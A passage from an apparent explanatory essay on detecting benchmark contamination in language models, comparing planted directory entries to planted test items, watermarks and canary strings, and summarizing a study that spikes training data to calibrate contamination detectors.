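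The planted entries made the copying look much more extensive than it was. They made up about 6 percent of the names the rival could have copied, but only 0.03 percent of its directory. A likely reason is that the rival's supervisor consulted Polk's book when a canvasser had left a gap, and a fictitious resident looks exactly like someone the canvasser missed.

A model could likewise derive most of its answers and fall back on memory only when reasoning fails. Planted items with random answers would then reveal recall every time, because reasoning can't solve them, but the model could still have derived its answers to ordinary questions.

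The tests of order and wording are even weaker evidence about a particular answer. In the watermark experiment, a single green prediction was only 1.06 times as likely (0.53/0.50) from the contaminated model as from a clean one. The evidence becomes overwhelming only over thousands of tokens. The watermark is also in the questions. A canary string has the same limitation. A name that only the hidden tests require is much stronger evidence about a single answer.

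Developers can measure how well exposure predicts recall in their own models. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes adding some test questions to the training data, so that the developer knows which ones the model has seen. The developer can then calibrate a detector on those questions and use it to correct the benchmark score. In the study's trials, the detectors were almost perfect on questions the model had seen many times but poor on those it had seen only a few times. The corrected averages were still closer to a clean model's score in most settings.
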